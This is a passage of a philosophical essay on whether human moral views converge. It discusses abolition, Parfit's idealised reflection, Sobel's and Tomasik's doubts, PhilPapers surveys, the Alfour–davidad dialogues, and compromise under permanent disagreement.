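- Governments can punish people who keep their old values. *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Its president said that he had received a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

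Scientists also have reputations to protect and powerful people to please, so their agreement might seem equally suspect. Hassan replies that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what kind of experiment would settle it. People in moral disputes use analogies and thought experiments, but they don't agree about what these prove.

This reply doesn't fully answer Huemer, who compares ethics with mathematics, where there are few experiments. But mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Moral philosophers have no similar standard, except perhaps when they show that a set of principles is inconsistent, as Arrhenius did in population ethics.

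### Why many norms might change together

Huemer could accept all these examples and still ask why so many norms changed in the same direction. It would be surprising if slavery ended because of eloquence, women got the vote because of fear, and torture stopped because of imitation, all within two centuries.

In *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2019), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes several influences that could have affected many norms at once. Societies came to have similar technologies and economies. People brought up their children in the new values, drew lessons from disasters, and tried to make their views more consistent. As societies dealt with one another more, they also needed norms that helped them cooperate.

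For example, schools and cities made it easier for workers and women to meet and to read the same pamphlets, which helps explain why both groups demanded the vote at around the same time. This explanation doesn't rely on moral facts, though it's compatible with them.

Hassan adds that an explanation based on what a value does for people can also predict the direction of change. He illustrates this with Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that weak and oppressed people promoted equality to protect themselves from the strong. If that were true, we would expect people in other unequal societies to develop similar values, and to extend equality as they found new ways to use it. Hassan doesn't defend the theory. He quotes the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who says we have too many good explanations of this kind and too little historical evidence to choose between them.

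Trying to make one's views more consistent, which is on Hopster's list, is a form of reasoning. People who share a starting point can reason their way to agreement whether or not there are moral facts. For instance, someone who thinks it is wrong to enslave white people may come to see that they have no good reason to treat black people differently. Such agreement would be enough for the convergence argument, at least among people with similar starting points.

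### What history would have to show

According to Hassan, Smith and Huemer need to show that moral argument caused the convergence, and that it persuaded people for good reasons. The American philosopher David Sobel makes a similar demand, and Hassan quotes him as saying that many past arguments were "addressed to those poorly positioned to object". Hassan gives the example of colonised peoples, whose rulers could deprive them of the means to keep up their own moral traditions.

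To separate the rival explanations, historians would need to look for different patterns.

| Main cause of agreement | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Good arguments | People change their minds after hearing both sides, even when it costs them something, and societies with little contact reach the same norms |
| Imitation or pressure | Norms spread through empires, alliances and trade, and weaken when the leading power declines |
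| Economic change | Societies with similar economies adopt similar norms, even without contact |
| Usefulness for cooperation | Norms come to protect people whose cooperation others need, and neglect everyone else |

The history of abolition gives some support to more than one of these. The mass petitions in Britain suggest that arguments mattered, but Britain also used force against Brazil's slave trade. The treatment of farm animals, who have nothing to bargain with, fits the last row.

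Whether a norm survives after pressure ends is a less reliable test than it seems. Hassan notes that later generations can sincerely adopt norms their ancestors accepted under pressure, as the Mormons seem to have done. Independent discovery would be better evidence, but it is rare because few societies have developed in isolation since writing began. It also wouldn't prove moral realism, since isolated human societies could agree because they have similar needs and emotions. To rule out that explanation, we would need to find very different creatures who had reached the same conclusions.

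### Parfit's hope and Sobel's doubt

Even if past convergence was not caused by reasoning, people might still converge through idealised reflection, the imagined process of thinking with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claims that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, carefully considered the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He believed that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, we would have to doubt that anyone can recognise moral truths.

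Parfit gave several reasons for hope. Many moral disagreements depend on disputed facts or religious beliefs, and self-interest distorts many others. He also argued that three theories usually seen as rivals support the same principles:

- A Kantian theory tells people to follow principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
- A contractualist theory tells them to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
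- Rule consequentialism tells them to follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

Parfit compared philosophers in these traditions to climbers going up different sides of the same mountain. But he had to revise the theories before they agreed, and he left out others, such as act utilitarianism. T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism Parfit had drawn on, replied in a paper titled "How I Am Not a Kantian". Susan Wolf argued that the traditions express different values, and that we shouldn't expect one principle to combine them.

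Sobel doubts that idealised reflection would lead everyone to agree. In "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999), he argued that Smith had given too little reason to think it would. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), he had questioned whether anyone could be fully informed about the lives they might lead. To compare two lives fairly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and knowing one can get in the way of knowing the other. Someone who has spent years as a sceptic can't then find out what it is like to live in a village where nobody has ever doubted. So the order of experiences matters, and no order is obviously the right one.

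### Many ways to reflect

Brian Tomasik develops this objection in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013). Every experience changes the brain, so anyone who describes idealised reflection has to decide which changes count as improvements. Reading philosophy presumably counts and brain damage doesn't, but it is less clear whether psychedelic mushrooms or a moving sermon would. People could use their own values to decide, but then they would need to know how to idealise those values, and so on without end.

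Tomasik thinks that people might eventually reach a stable set of views, but that there are many such sets. Someone who studied biology might end up with different views from someone who studied international relations. He says the core of his own view, that reducing extreme suffering is overwhelmingly important, was fixed by the time he was 19. If people settle on their basic values when young, the result of idealised reflection may depend heavily on which ideas they meet first.

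Suppose Nora believes that an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's, that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a small pleasure, and that she may eat meat from factory farms. Once she learns how these farms treat animals, she can keep any two beliefs but not all three. If she visits a farm first, she may give up meat. If she first reads about medicines tested on mice, she may decide that animals matter less than people. Both outcomes are consistent, and neither depends on a factual mistake.

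Tomasik suggests one could try many starting points and methods of reflection to see which outcomes are most common. This might show that some moral views are unstable. But the result would depend on the starting points, and he doesn't think there is a neutral way to choose them.

A related reason for caution, given in *Convergence and Compromise*, is that people may agree about morality today partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, they may end up very far apart.

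In a simple model, more reflection leads to more disagreement unless something keeps pulling people back towards a common point, and even a weak pull is enough to limit how far apart they get. Suppose two people start at the same point and each takes one-metre steps in random directions, where the steps represent reflection and the distance between the people represents their disagreement. After 100 steps, they are typically about 14 metres apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141 metres. Now suppose that before each step, something also pulls each of them 1% of the way back towards the starting point. They then typically stay about 10 metres apart, however long they walk.

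A moral realist would say that better arguments move people toward agreement. Someone who rejects realism might say that shared human needs do, though these may be too general to settle detailed questions.

### People who reflect for a living

Hassan says his objections apply to ordinary people but not obviously to moral philosophers, who spend their careers weighing arguments. If reflection makes views converge, philosophers should agree with one another more than most people do. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The 2009 survey had 931 respondents from 99 leading departments, and the 2020 survey had 1,785 from a wider range of institutions.

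The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each of three ethical theories. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

| Theory | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |

The increases don't mean that all three theories became more popular, because people could choose more than one theory in 2020. In 2009, those who wanted to combine theories counted among the 32% who gave some other answer. But no theory had a majority in either survey, although philosophers have argued about versions of all three for more than two hundred years.

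Philosophers agreed more about whether there are moral facts than about which theory describes them. The share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism was 56% in 2009 and 62% in 2020.

They also agreed more about some particular cases. In 2020, 63% would turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, while 13% would not. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought the death penalty was not. They were more divided on eating meat, which 48% thought was permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. So people can agree about much of what to do without agreeing about why. But most of these philosophers worked in universities in rich, English-speaking countries, and their colleagues in other departments might give similar answers without having studied ethics.

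The surveys are a weak test of idealised reflection for other reasons too. Philosophers make their careers partly by disagreeing with one another, so they may exaggerate small differences. They may also have become philosophers because they enjoyed defending unusual views. Even a long career is short compared with the reflection Parfit imagined.

Expertise may not remove the errors that idealised reflection is supposed to remove. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. In a 2015 study, they asked philosophers to think carefully before answering, and the order still made a difference.

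### Would committed explorers meet?

Defenders of convergence can reply that human beings have not reflected for long enough. In a 2026 dialogue between Gabriel Alfour and a researcher known as davidad, who both work on AI safety, davidad argues that there is a single concept of goodness, which sufficiently capable minds would discover (Alfour and davidad, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*). He compares it to the integral in mathematics, which is a simple idea even though people have to learn many seemingly unrelated tricks to calculate integrals. He would expect aliens to use mostly the same tricks.

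Alfour replies that if morality were like this, we would already have classes of moral problems with accepted solutions. Davidad suggests that we do have some, such as rights to life and property and the rule of law. He adds that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour answers that people still attach so many qualifications to these rights that they can't really understand them.

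Davidad then claims that if people are committed to exploring, their paths will depend mostly on which explanations occur to them, but "the endpoints will converge". Alfour says this is false for human lifetimes, because many great thinkers were committed to exploring and did not converge. Davidad agrees and says he isn't talking about the human scale.

If, as he concedes, no human lifetime is long enough, then neither a thousand years of philosophical disagreement nor the agreements people have reached is evidence for or against convergence. Alfour's point is better evidence about what to expect from actual people, but he gives no names. A fair test would also have to count the questions on which great thinkers did come to agree, such as slavery, which Aristotle defended and hardly any philosopher would defend now.

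In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, another dialogue, between tutor vals and davidad, davidad accepts that human values depend on the path people have taken, but still expects values to converge. He thinks independent minds would come to value compassion, consciousness and the absence of coercion, but might not agree on "one person, one vote", because some minds would be hard to count as individuals. His reason resembles Critch's argument about norms that civilisations would share without meeting, and depends on speculative claims about how minds elsewhere in reality would reason, which nobody knows how to test.

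Davidad and Alfour name some signs of progress. Alfour would be impressed if people solved some long-standing disputes, such as those over abortion, euthanasia and prison, and the solutions became common knowledge. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will be gone by 2032, although most people may not yet know the answers. They disagreed about abortion themselves. Davidad gave it almost no moral weight in the first weeks of pregnancy and very great weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour doubted that viability was the right dividing line, since most babies would die without their parents anyway.

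### Why agreement about health may not last

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect most people with power to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, even with far more time and better advice.

The motivational condition requires people to want to do what is best, not just to want to do things that happen to be good. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better and carried on as before, she would not meet the condition, because she would be motivated by helping the poor and not by doing what is best.

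People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom to choose are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them and still disagree about what ultimately matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a hospital. If they had much greater resources, the first might try to create endless bliss without any desires, and the second could regard that as a terrible waste of a life.

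MacAskill and Moorhouse see little hope of agreement whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people don't care about them once they learn them, or avoid learning them at all. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to agree in detail. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure could disagree about which experiences were the most pleasant.

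Agreement on the best possible future is a high standard, and the convergence argument doesn't have to meet it. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a few small mistakes can make a future fall far short of the best one. Two societies could disagree about the best possible future and still agree that nobody should be tortured or go hungry. Their argument is strong against complete agreement, but much weaker against agreement on norms that protect everyone's basic interests.

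### Compromise without agreement

People whose moral views don't converge may still be able to make deals. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Annie stops dropping litter, Bob starts recycling, and both think the world is better for it.

Such deals work best when people care about different things. If one group values only happiness and another only wisdom, each might get half of what it wants if they divide their resources equally, but nearly all of it if they build a society of people who are both happy and wise. Groups with similar values can find it harder to compromise. For example, two groups that both care most about worship but worship different gods may have little to offer each other.

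Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Bob might then wish he had never met her, whether he pays or not. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value that compromise creates.

Tomasik also sees convergence mainly as a way to reach compromises. He doesn't think other people's disagreement obliges him to change his moral views, but he welcomes shared norms because they help people cooperate instead of fighting. He expects such norms to reflect each side's bargaining power, just as pressure from slaves and slaveholders shaped the terms of abolition. These norms would leave out animals, except to the extent that people care about them. Tomasik accepts that such a compromise may be the best anyone can get, but he doesn't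 call it right for that reason.

### Treating disagreement as permanent

Leibo and colleagues go further and propose that people should plan as if moral disagreement will never end. They contrast this with "mistake theory", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the view that people disagree because someone has made an error, so the remedy is better information or reasoning. Leibo and colleagues would instead ask how people who will go on disagreeing can live together.

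They wrote their four principles for designers of AI systems, but took them from ideas about how human societies work:

- Judge conduct by what is appropriate in a particular setting.
- Let communities adapt rules to their own needs.
- Keep revising the rules as circumstances change.
- Divide authority among several centres instead of giving it all to one.

One of their arguments challenges Walzer's distinction between thin and thick morality. They accept that some moral principles are common to all cultures and others are not, but doubt that people can tell which of their own are shared. People learn both kinds in the same way during childhood, and others punish them for breaking either. If people can't tell the two apart, someone who reports what any reasonable person would agree to may only be describing the norms of their own society. This is a problem for idealised reflection because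 its designers have to decide which beliefs to treat as errors.

The argument is less damaging when people can compare societies. Curry and colleagues' comparison of 60 societies suggests that researchers can discover shared principles even if individuals can't find them by introspection.

Leibo and colleagues recognise that one community's norms often affect people outside it, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Letting each community follow its own rules does not settle that dispute, because the baker and the couple belong to communities with different rules. Courts or legislatures have to decide, and the losing side has to accept their authority. So even people who permanently disagree about morality need to agree on some procedures.

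Planning for permanent disagreement also risks leaving serious wrongs in place. In 1780, it would have seemed reasonable to assume that the dispute over slavery would never end, and to let each colony keep its own rules. Leibo and colleagues could object that the slaves had never accepted those rules. But the colonies' laws gave slaves no say, so outsiders acting on that objection would have had to challenge the slaveholders' norms instead of accommodating them. Expecting eventual agreement is risky too, because people who are sure that everyone will come to agree with them may see little reason to wait for that agreement.
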